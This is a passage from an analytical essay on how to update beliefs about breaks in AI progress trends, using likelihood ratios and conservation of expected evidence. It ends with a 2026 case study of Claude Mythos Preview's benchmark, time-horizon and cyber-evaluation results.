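Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, and each has a 1% chance of being astonished by an ordinary release and a 10% chance after a break. If a listener picks one of them in advance and that person is astonished, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the probability of a break rises to 34%. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 will be astonished by an ordinary release is

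$$1 - 0.99^{1000} = 99.996\%$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new release broke the trend, and that 1,000 researchers see it. About 10 of them would be astonished if the trend held, and about 100 if it broke. At least one would almost certainly be astonished either way, so learning that an astonished researcher exists has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 and leaves the probability of a break at 5%. Even an ordinary release would supply enough astonished researchers for a long article. Knowing how many of the 1,000 were astonished would be much more useful, because a count near 100 would be strong evidence of a break.

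The selection rule can reverse the meaning of a true report. Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences) gives an example. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he chose those three flips before looking, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If he always names three heads when there are at least three, it is 59%. If he names every head he saw, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%.

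Selected reports still have some value as evidence. Read the Sequences warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore anything unwelcome. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that it is hard to make a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case is some evidence even from someone paid to make it. A reader can weigh such a report by comparing what the reporter found with what the same search would have turned up after an ordinary release. A reporter could easily find five researchers calling a model "incredible" after any release, but would have more trouble finding five whose published upper bounds the model beat.

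### Three people at one demonstration

Suppose three researchers with no dated forecasts watch the same demonstration and are all astonished. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would be valid only if their reports were independent once we know whether the trend broke, and they aren't, because all three researchers are reacting to the same demonstration. Multiplying anyway would give $2.8^3 \approx 22$ and raise the probability of a break from 5% to 54%.

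A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Say the demonstration is dazzling 80% of the time after a break and 20% of the time otherwise. A researcher is astonished by 85% of dazzling demonstrations and 10% of dull ones. Each researcher is then astonished 70% of the time after a break and 25% of the time after an ordinary release, exactly as in the table. For three astonished researchers, the likelihood ratio is

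$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.85^3 + 0.2 \times 0.1^3}{0.2 \times 0.85^3 + 0.8 \times 0.1^3} \approx 4.0$$

so the probability of a break is 17%, well short of 54%.

A larger audience can't raise the likelihood ratio above 4. Each extra astonished person makes it more certain that the demonstration was dazzling, but a dazzling demonstration is only four times as likely if the trend has broken as if it hasn't. The company also chose what to show, and if it gives a dazzling demonstration for every release, the ratio falls towards 1.

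Three researchers who each tried the model on their own long-standing problems would be closer to independent, but they would still share some influences, such as the company's announcement and one another's posts. The right figure would therefore be between 2.8 and 22.

### Data the listener can already see

Suppose a listener reads that a new model has beaten the calibrated tracker's upper bound, and raises the probability of a break to 39%. The tracker then posts that she is astonished by the score. The probability should stay at 39%, because she is reacting to a score the listener has already taken into account. Applying the ratio of 12 again would count the same evidence twice and raise the probability to 88%.

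*Argument Screens Off Authority*, from Read the Sequences, explains the principle with a garden sprinkler. It runs for a tenth of the night, and while it is on there is a 90% chance that the path is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery path at 9%. Someone who also knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and whether it is night no longer matters, because night makes the path slippery only through the sprinkler. An expert's opinion is similarly connected to the truth through the evidence she has seen, so it adds very little for a listener who has all that evidence and can understand it.

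The score is also better evidence than the reaction to it, because it shows the size of the miss. Say the noise around the ECI line is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, which puts the top of a 90% range about 5 points above the line, as in Epoch AI's interval. A break that adds 5.7 points would then beat that bound about 60% of the time. For a score $x$ points above the line, the likelihood ratio is

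$$\exp\!\left(\frac{5.7\,x}{9} - \frac{5.7^2}{18}\right)$$

If the score is 5 points above the trend line, the likelihood ratio is 3.9 and the probability of a break is 17%. At 9 points, the ratio is 49 and the probability is 72%. The tracker might be astonished by either score. The 39% in the table averages over all the scores that would beat her bound, so a listener who knows the actual score doesn't need it.

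An expert's reaction still adds information when she knows something the public data omit, as staff at an AI company may. Her calm about a high score would also be informative if she knew of a flaw in the test. *Read the Sequences* leaves room for some trust in experts, because they have usually heard the counterarguments and have judgement they can't fully put into words. But if the tracker says she is astonished partly because of private tests, the best response is to ask for the tests.

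### Conservation of expected evidence

A listener who would raise the probability of a break if the tracker were astonished must lower it if she isn't. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule. If $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ the evidence that may or may not turn up, then

$$P(H) = P(H|E)\,P(E) + P(H|\neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

Your current probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. In the tracker's case, there is a 7.75% chance that the result will beat her bound, which would raise her probability of a break to 38.7%, and a 92.25% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 2.2%. The weighted average is 5%, her current probability, because the small fall is much more likely than the large rise.

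Some ways of interpreting releases break this rule. Suppose a commentator treats an impressive release as proof that progress is accelerating, and a dull one as proof that the company is hiding its best model. No release could make him less confident, so none should make him more confident either. The essay's example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. A prisoner's fear was taken as proof of her guilt, and so was a lack of fear, since witches were said to put on a bold front. Someone who heard about a single trial would hear only one of these arguments, which Yudkowsky gives as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance.

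### Carlsmith's limits

Carlsmith derives a limit from the same rule. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. In general, the chance of an $x$-fold rise can't be more than $1/x$. If someone's probability is now $p$ and has a chance $q$ of rising to $xp$, that possibility alone contributes $q \times xp$ to the average of their possible future probabilities. That average must equal $p$, and no probability is negative, so $q$ can't exceed $1/x$.

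If you start with a 5% probability that the trend has broken, the chance that your estimate ever reaches 10% is at most one half, and the chance that it reaches 50% is at most one in ten. The chance that it reaches 38.7% is at most 13%. In the tracker's case that chance is only 7.75%, because a result inside her range still leaves a 2.2% chance of a break.

Carlsmith was writing about the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and he was worried about people whose gut feelings lag behind their considered beliefs. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". Today this person puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages to 18%. But if they were faced with a scary smart GPT-6, they would say 50%. Someone could exploit this gap by offering them $30 today for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe,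 with the sale going through only if GPT-6 is scary smart. The person would agree, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, but when the time comes they would think it is worth $50. If they trust their later judgement, their probability today should be 42%.

The same test works for trends. Suppose someone gives a 5% probability that the next release will break the trend, but also thinks there is a 60% chance that it will amaze them into raising that probability to 40%. Their probability today should then be at least $0.6 \times 0.4 = 24\%$. Either they already think a break is more likely than they say, or they should expect to discount their own amazement. Discounting is the better choice for someone who underestimates exponential growth and is amazed every year.

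A related test is how much a person's beliefs have moved. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by adding up the squares of every change in a probability. They show that if someone starts at probability $p$ and follows Bayes' rule until the answer is known, the expected total is $p(1-p)$. For someone who starts at 5% on whether experts will eventually agree that the trend broke in a particular year, that is 0.0475. Rising to 40% after an exciting release and falling back to 5% adds 0.245, about five times as much. Four such round trips add up to 0.98, a total that a Bayesian would reach less than 5% of the time.

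Augenblick and Rabin also examined more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. People who revised their forecasts unusually far on one event tended to do so on others, so excessive revision seems to be a lasting trait. A listener can therefore learn which commentators change their views too much and react less to them.

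### When the direction is predictable

The rule allows you to predict which way you will probably change your mind, though people sometimes take it to forbid this. Carlsmith's example is someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise by one point, which is balanced by a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points.

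abramdemski, in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, makes the same point about a universal law that someone already mostly believes. Each day without a counterexample makes them slightly surer, and they can expect this to go on happening. Likewise, someone who thinks a release will probably be on trend should expect to be a little surer of that once the scores come in.

A probability can also be likely to rise even though the event is unlikely. In a case that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. They should be 80% sure that no sign will appear, which would raise that chance to 10%. An AI forecaster might similarly think that a break in the trend needs a much larger training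 run, which will probably go ahead but probably won't cause a break. When a company announces the run, she should become slightly more confident of a break, as she expected to. She needs a further reason to become far more confident.

A report of astonishment should, on average, move you towards the truth, whatever the truth is. Fernandez (2019) states this as a theorem in *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*. The probability you expect to assign to the true answer can't be lower after seeing the evidence than before. In the tracker's case, it rises from 90.5% to 92.4%. The improvement is small because most releases are ordinary and the listener already thought so.

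### Learning that a source was poor

Surprise can be a good reason to trust a forecaster less, even when the trend has held. Suppose a listener trusted two forecasters equally, the trend tracker who gave a 40% chance to a time horizon of around 12 hours and the generalist who gave it 10%. If the model's time horizon turns out to be 12 hours, the tracker had given that result four times the probability, so the listener should now give 80% of their trust to the tracker and 20% to the generalist. If they had mostly been reading the generalist, they will probably feel surprised, and they will have good reason to trust him less. But the trend line also pointed to 12 hours, so the result should make them slightly less inclined to believe the trend has broken.

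People who are astonished by a result because a forecaster misled them should change whom they listen to. If they conclude instead that progress has sped up, they will expect too much from the next model and keep reading the same forecaster. One result is weak evidence about a forecaster, so they should lower their trust more if he has missed in the same direction before. The same applies when the poor source is their own method, such as judging progress by how chatbots feel to use.

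Carlsmith's rules can flag a change of mind as suspicious, but they can't show whether the old estimate or the new one was wrong. If someone's probability of a break goes from 1% to 20% after an on-trend release, the jump should have been very unlikely by their own earlier estimate. They may have overreacted, or the 1% may have been careless. Carlsmith says that he published a 5% probability of catastrophe in 2021 and more than doubled it soon afterwards, a change that, by his own rule, he should have thought less than 50% likely. He considers whether new evidence justified the change, but allows that he may simply have been wrong, and recommends saying "oops" and trying to be right now.

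Many of the probabilities people state are barely estimates. Carlsmith imagines someone who insists on hearing the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person says one in $10^{50}$, then changes it to one in $10^{40}$. The second number is ten billion times the first, though nothing has happened in between. If a commentator who gives numbers this way announces that a release has multiplied their estimate by ten, a listener shouldn't treat the ten as a likelihood ratio. The commentator may only have started thinking about the question.

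### If nobody knows the likelihoods

The likelihoods in these calculations are invented, and nobody has measured how often ordinary releases astonish researchers. To show which conclusions depend on the inputs, the table first varies the likelihoods over ranges that seem plausible, keeping the prior at 5%, and then varies the prior, keeping the original likelihoods.

| Report | Chances tried if the trend broke | Chances tried if it held | Probability of a break | With a 2% prior | With a 10% prior |
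|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public astonished | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 4% to 11% | 3% | 14% |
| Researcher astonished, no forecast | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5% to 32% | 5% | 24% |
| Calibrated tracker's bound beaten | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.03 to 0.1 | 14% to 61% | 20% | 57% |
| Calibrated tracker's bound not beaten | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.9 to 0.97 | 0.5% to 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Overconfident tracker's bound beaten | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 7% to 20% | 4% | 18% |

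Across all of these ranges, a miss by the calibrated tracker counts for more than the public's astonishment. With a 5% prior, the tracker's miss raises the probability of a break to at least 14%, while the public's astonishment raises it to at most 11%. Researchers without forecasts could be nearly as informative as the tracker or no more informative than the public, so we can't rank them without knowing more about the individual. The claim that the trend has probably held even after the tracker's miss fails if her false alarms are rare enough or if the prior is 10%.

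You need only one of the two invented numbers to put a ceiling on how far a report should move you. The chance of a report after a break can't be more than 1, so the likelihood ratio can't be more than 1 divided by the chance of a report after an ordinary release. If 60% of ordinary releases astonish a particular person, their astonishment can't raise a 5% probability of a break above about 8%, however reliably they react to breaks. If 25% do, the ceiling is about 17%, and if 5% do, it is about 51%.

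A listener can estimate a person's false-alarm rate, meaning how often on-trend releases astonish them, from their past reactions, but the record will usually be short. Someone who stayed calm through ten on-trend releases could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26%, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 calm reactions in a row, and few people have reacted publicly to that many releases. Forecasters who give ranges for many different quantities can build up a record much faster, because each range has a stated chance of missing and anyone can count the misses.

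## A test case in 2026: the release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Only partners who maintain important software got access, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Most of the people the model surprised had therefore never used it. They were reacting to Anthropic's own figures, to one another and later to a few outside tests, whose results differed on how far ahead it was.

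### April: Anthropic's own index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the announcement, reported "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" for Mythos over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. But a new model should beat a two-month-old one even if progress is going at its usual speed. The card also contained a better test, which compared Mythos with a trend.

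Anthropic had applied Epoch AI's method for the ECI to different data, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It called the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, and warned that the scores aren't comparable with the public ones. It then kept only the Claude models that had set a company record, fitted one straight line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Using each of the three models before Mythos as the breakpoint gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

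Most of that spread comes from where the breakpoint is. If a new model lands $x$ points above an old line of slope $s$, and the breakpoint lies $g$ years earlier, then roughly

$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{x}{s\,g}$$

Anthropic later put the old slope at 13.6 points a year and Mythos at 5.8 points above the line. That gap is the same wherever the breakpoint is placed, but the ratio of the new slope to the old changes. It is 3.6 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos, and 2.2 with it at Opus 4.5, four and a half months before. It would be 1.4 with a breakpoint a year before Mythos.

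After the release, some people multiplied the highest ratio, 4.3 times the old rate, by the two months since Opus 4.6 and concluded that Anthropic had made 8.6 months of progress in that time. But the later trend line behind that ratio rests on two models, so multiplying its slope by two months only recovers the size of one jump, and less reliably than measuring the jump directly. The scores read off Anthropic's chart show a gain of about 8 points, or six months of progress at the old rate. Since two months had passed, Mythos was about four months ahead by that reading, and about five by Anthropic's figure of 5.8 points.

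Anthropic acknowledged that few benchmarks are hard enough to place a model at Mythos's level, so its score has large error bars and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered it. It also said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue. It credited the gains to advances by human researchers, which it declined to describe, and pointed out that any help Mythos gave to Anthropic's research would show up only in later models.

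On 7 April, a careful reader could conclude that Anthropic had probably broken from its own trend. The reader could conclude much less about the field, because the evidence was one data point on a private index that compared Claude models only with each other.

### Is a bigger model a break?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed. Mythos is larger than the Opus models, and Anthropic charged five times as much for its output. A larger model should do better than a smaller one of the same date, so Mythos should land above a line drawn through smaller models.

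His view was more mixed, though. He thought Anthropic's new ability to train a useful model of that size was "effectively a trend break", and that the trend for Claude models alone had broken. Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and concluded that Claude had only gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, with no acceleration in the field. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the conversion meant much. Zvi accepted it but disagreed with Naam's conclusion. He reasoned that Claude models had usually scored lower on the index than OpenAI's, so one that didn't should change what people expect of the next Claude model.

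Under the definition used here, a departure from the trend is still a break when its cause is known, as it was for nuclear weapons. The size argument does help in judging whether to expect a one-time jump or a new rate of progress, because moving to a larger class of model raises the level once, and the gain repeats only if the company keeps moving to larger classes. Some evidence for a jump came nine days after Mythos, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a model in its older class, and placed it 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual error. But Mythos couldn't have helped much in building Opus 4.7 in that time, so the result didn't rule out faster progress later.

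Zvi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought Mythos's hacking ability mostly reflected continuous improvement. Scores on Cybench had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Alexander also pointed out that a pass mark, like a single steep benchmark, can make a steady gain look sudden.

The most quoted cyber result of April had a pass mark of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *How good is Mythos?*, a May analysis on the blog Point Estimate, Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. The four extra steps are a better guide to the size of the gain than the first completion.

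### May: METR's tasks run out

METR tested an early version of Mythos in March and added the model to its chart on 8 May, the same day it issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimated 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The chart set off alarm on social media, and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster known for sobriety, worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. A trend line through the record horizons from o1-preview to Opus 4.6 doubles about every 113 days and reaches about 13 hours on 7 April. A horizon of 16 hours would be about a month ahead of that line. The bottom of METR's interval is a little over two months behind the line and the top is nearly eight months ahead, so the measurement was compatible with a slowdown, a continuing trend or a large jump.

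On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 to 3 hours. Donahue combined each model's benchmark scores into a single number, much as the ECI does, and fitted a curve relating that number to METR's horizons for 14 models since o1. Other curves and subsets of models gave 50% horizons from 8 to 27 hours.

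METR's results matched his main forecast of 16 hours, though METR reported only "at least 16 hours," which any higher forecast would also have matched. The match shows that Mythos's horizon was consistent with its benchmark scores, but not whether those scores had departed from the trend, because he took them as given.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that METR's 80% chart looked less ominous. Mythos's 80% horizon was indeed lower, at 3 hours 6 minutes, which is well inside the range that METR can measure. But the same kind of line through past 80% records gives only about 2 hours for 7 April, so Mythos was two to three months ahead of the trend, a bigger lead than its best estimate at 50% gives. Even that lead isn't clear evidence of a break, because OpenAI's o3 was slightly further above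 the 80% line in April 2025 and the trend later caught up.

### The forecasters' 80% horizon

On 20 April, when the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey asking its LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR's figure for Mythos was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two.

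The experts' forecast missed partly because of Mythos and partly because of the forecasters. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to 3.4 hours in September and about 6 hours by the end of December, so the forecast would have failed even without Mythos.

The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's rate for the whole period since 2019, which would give 3.7 hours by December. They may have extended the long-run trend even though the recent one was steeper. If so, Mythos surprised them because the rate had changed in 2024 with the first reasoning models.

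The forecasters were also slow to use public news. Anthropic had announced Mythos 13 days before the survey opened, and Donahue had already put its 80% horizon at 2 to 3 hours. The panel's median forecast implied only a small gain over his estimate in eight months. The panel's longer forecasts were similarly cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. But eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, so even at METR's doubling rate since 2019, a model would get there around January 2027.

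### The broad index and the date problem

Marcus also cited a graph of Naam's on which Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos in its table, so outsiders had to estimate one. Point Estimate did this in three ways:

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.35 | about 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
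| A harder coding test substituted and others added | 161.5 | about 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from Anthropic's AECI | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

Epoch AI's trend line was at about 159.6 on 7 April, and a model would have needed about 164.5 to exceed the 90% interval around it. All three estimates are well inside that interval.

Some of the inputs have problems. Mythos's most impressive score was 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, ten months ahead of that benchmark's trend. But OpenAI had found in February that at least 16% of the problems were faulty, so a model could hardly score that high without having seen some answers. Point Estimate preferred a newer coding test, SWE-bench Pro, on which Mythos was three months ahead, though Anthropic itself estimated a higher chance of memorised answers there.

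Mythos's lead of one or two months on the trend is also too small to be reliable, given the doubt about when the model arrived. Point Estimate dated other models by when they became generally available, but dated Mythos by its announcement. Dating Mythos a month later shortens its lead by a month, so using a public release in May or June would have removed the lead. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and counting from then would lengthen it.

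Benjamin Todd noted that outsiders thought Mythos was on trend on the ECI, while on Anthropic's version, the AECI, it represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter replied that both claims rest on the same Anthropic data. That is true of the conversion from AECI, but Point Estimate's first two methods used published benchmark scores. The results are compatible in any case, since Anthropic's models had been catching up with the field.

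### The cyber tests

General indices include few measures of hacking, but AISI tracks it separately. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, describes a set of short cybersecurity tasks with an 80% time horizon, calculated much as METR does. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the revised estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, were both well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were "an isolated break" or the start of a faster trend.

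AISI couldn't say how far above the trend Mythos was because, like METR, it was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the model. Only six of its tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text each attempt could use.

News reports suggested that OpenAI had already caught up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step simulation in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put them at a similar level, and added that AISI regarded hacking ability as a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomy. But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos. A newer version completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second simulation, which no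 model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 on the first simulation. The difference between 6 and 3 isn't decisive, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in Mythos's favour about 18% of the time.

By the end of May, a careful reader had good reason to think that AI cyber ability had changed and that OpenAI's model shared some of the change. There was still no good estimate of how large the change was.

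### June: Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score, as the ECI does for general ability, and compared Mythos with the straight line that models had followed since early 2025. The April version of Mythos, which Anthropic's partners had received, was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

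A month earlier, Point Estimate had pooled the cyber tests then available and estimated that Mythos was only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, slightly behind GPT-5.5. The two analyses differ partly because some of the earlier results came from the early version of Mythos, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated. On CyberGym, for example, Mythos scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Point Estimate took that near-tie as its strongest evidence against a large jump, while Epoch AI suspects that both models were close to the highest score the test allows. Newer benchmarks with room for higher scores showed a clearer difference between the models.

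Epoch AI chose the contents of its index after everyone knew Mythos was strong, so it had more freedom than a forecaster who names a measure in advance. Much of the lead comes from four of the tests. Still, the whole interval is above zero, and AISI's horizon, which the institute was already calculating before the release, supports the same conclusion.

The index mostly measures how well a model exploits a known flaw. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find new flaws, so the available evidence was a count of what companies reported. Among 21 organisations, serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing had offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and a company that searches three times as much may find three times as many flaws with the same tool. Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of more searching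 from that of a better model. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, which is very heavily checked and had already been searched with AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools.

### A jump, a new rate or neither

Later models help to settle some of the measures.

| Measure | Mythos against the earlier trend | Later evidence | Best reading |
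|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, by outside estimates | 1 to 2 months ahead | Later records stayed near the old line | Neither |
| Anthropic's AECI | About 5 months ahead | METR found a steeper slope, using unreleased models | Probably a new rate, at Anthropic |
| METR's 50% horizon | 2 months behind to 8 ahead | No newer model on the chart by September | Can't tell |
| METR's 80% horizon | 2 to 3 months ahead | No newer model on the chart by September | Within past scatter |
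| AISI's cyber horizon | Above both trends | GPT-5.5 also above | A break, type unknown |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | About 7 months ahead | Mythos 5 only modestly better | A break, more like a jump |

The ECI provides the clearest evidence. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on 23 April, about as high as the outside estimates for Mythos, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 on 9 June. No model beat that score for the next twelve weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, so by the start of September the record was almost 3 points below the trend line. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI scored it at 167, which is 1.7 points above the line. Both gaps are within the noise. If the industry's rate of progress had doubled in April, the line would have been at about 171 by then.

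METR later found that progress on Anthropic's own index had been faster since October 2025. This is evidence against a one-off jump, because it places Mythos on a steeper trend that had already begun. The speed-up was smaller when METR included other companies' models, so the new rate is much better established for Anthropic than for the field.

There is little cyber evidence since June. Anthropic described Mythos 5, released two months after the Preview, as only modestly better at cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated tasks, it completed 36.7% of runs, against 29.2% for the Preview. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the smaller class released seven weeks after the Preview, completed 16.6%. These results fit both a jump due to size followed by ordinary progress and a faster rate of progress, and two months is too short to distinguish them.

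### Whose surprise was informative

AISI's surprise was the most useful because AISI had fitted a trend before the result, on a named measure with known weaknesses. It was evidence of a break in one kind of ability, which AISI called narrow. In the terms of the last section, this was a miss by a calibrated tracker, although AISI kept its February estimate internal until May, so outsiders have to trust that it dates from February.

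LEAP's forecasters were surprised by time horizons that had departed only slightly from their recent trend. Their error is better evidence that they expect too little growth in time horizons than that time horizons began growing faster in April. Ajeya Cotra had already raised her forecast a month before the announcement. Wildeford's alarm was justified only as a concern about METR's test, which had run out of long tasks. That would have happened soon even on the old trend.

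People who had used the model had less reason for surprise once their claims were checked. In the first weeks, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first looked, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

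The calm observers were also right about different things. Marcus and Naam had the better case on the broad index, where scores since April have supported them. But neither the ECI nor Marcus's point about the 50% bar was a good reason for calm about hacking, where both AISI and Epoch AI found a break. Zvi thought people should have foreseen abilities like these arriving soon, but that their timing and suddenness were surprising, probably even to Anthropic. He gave no date or number for what he had expected, so we can't tell how much of that surprise reflected a change in the trend. Marcus predicted that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the paid online jobs in the Remote Labor Index benchmark, so a score well above that would count against him.
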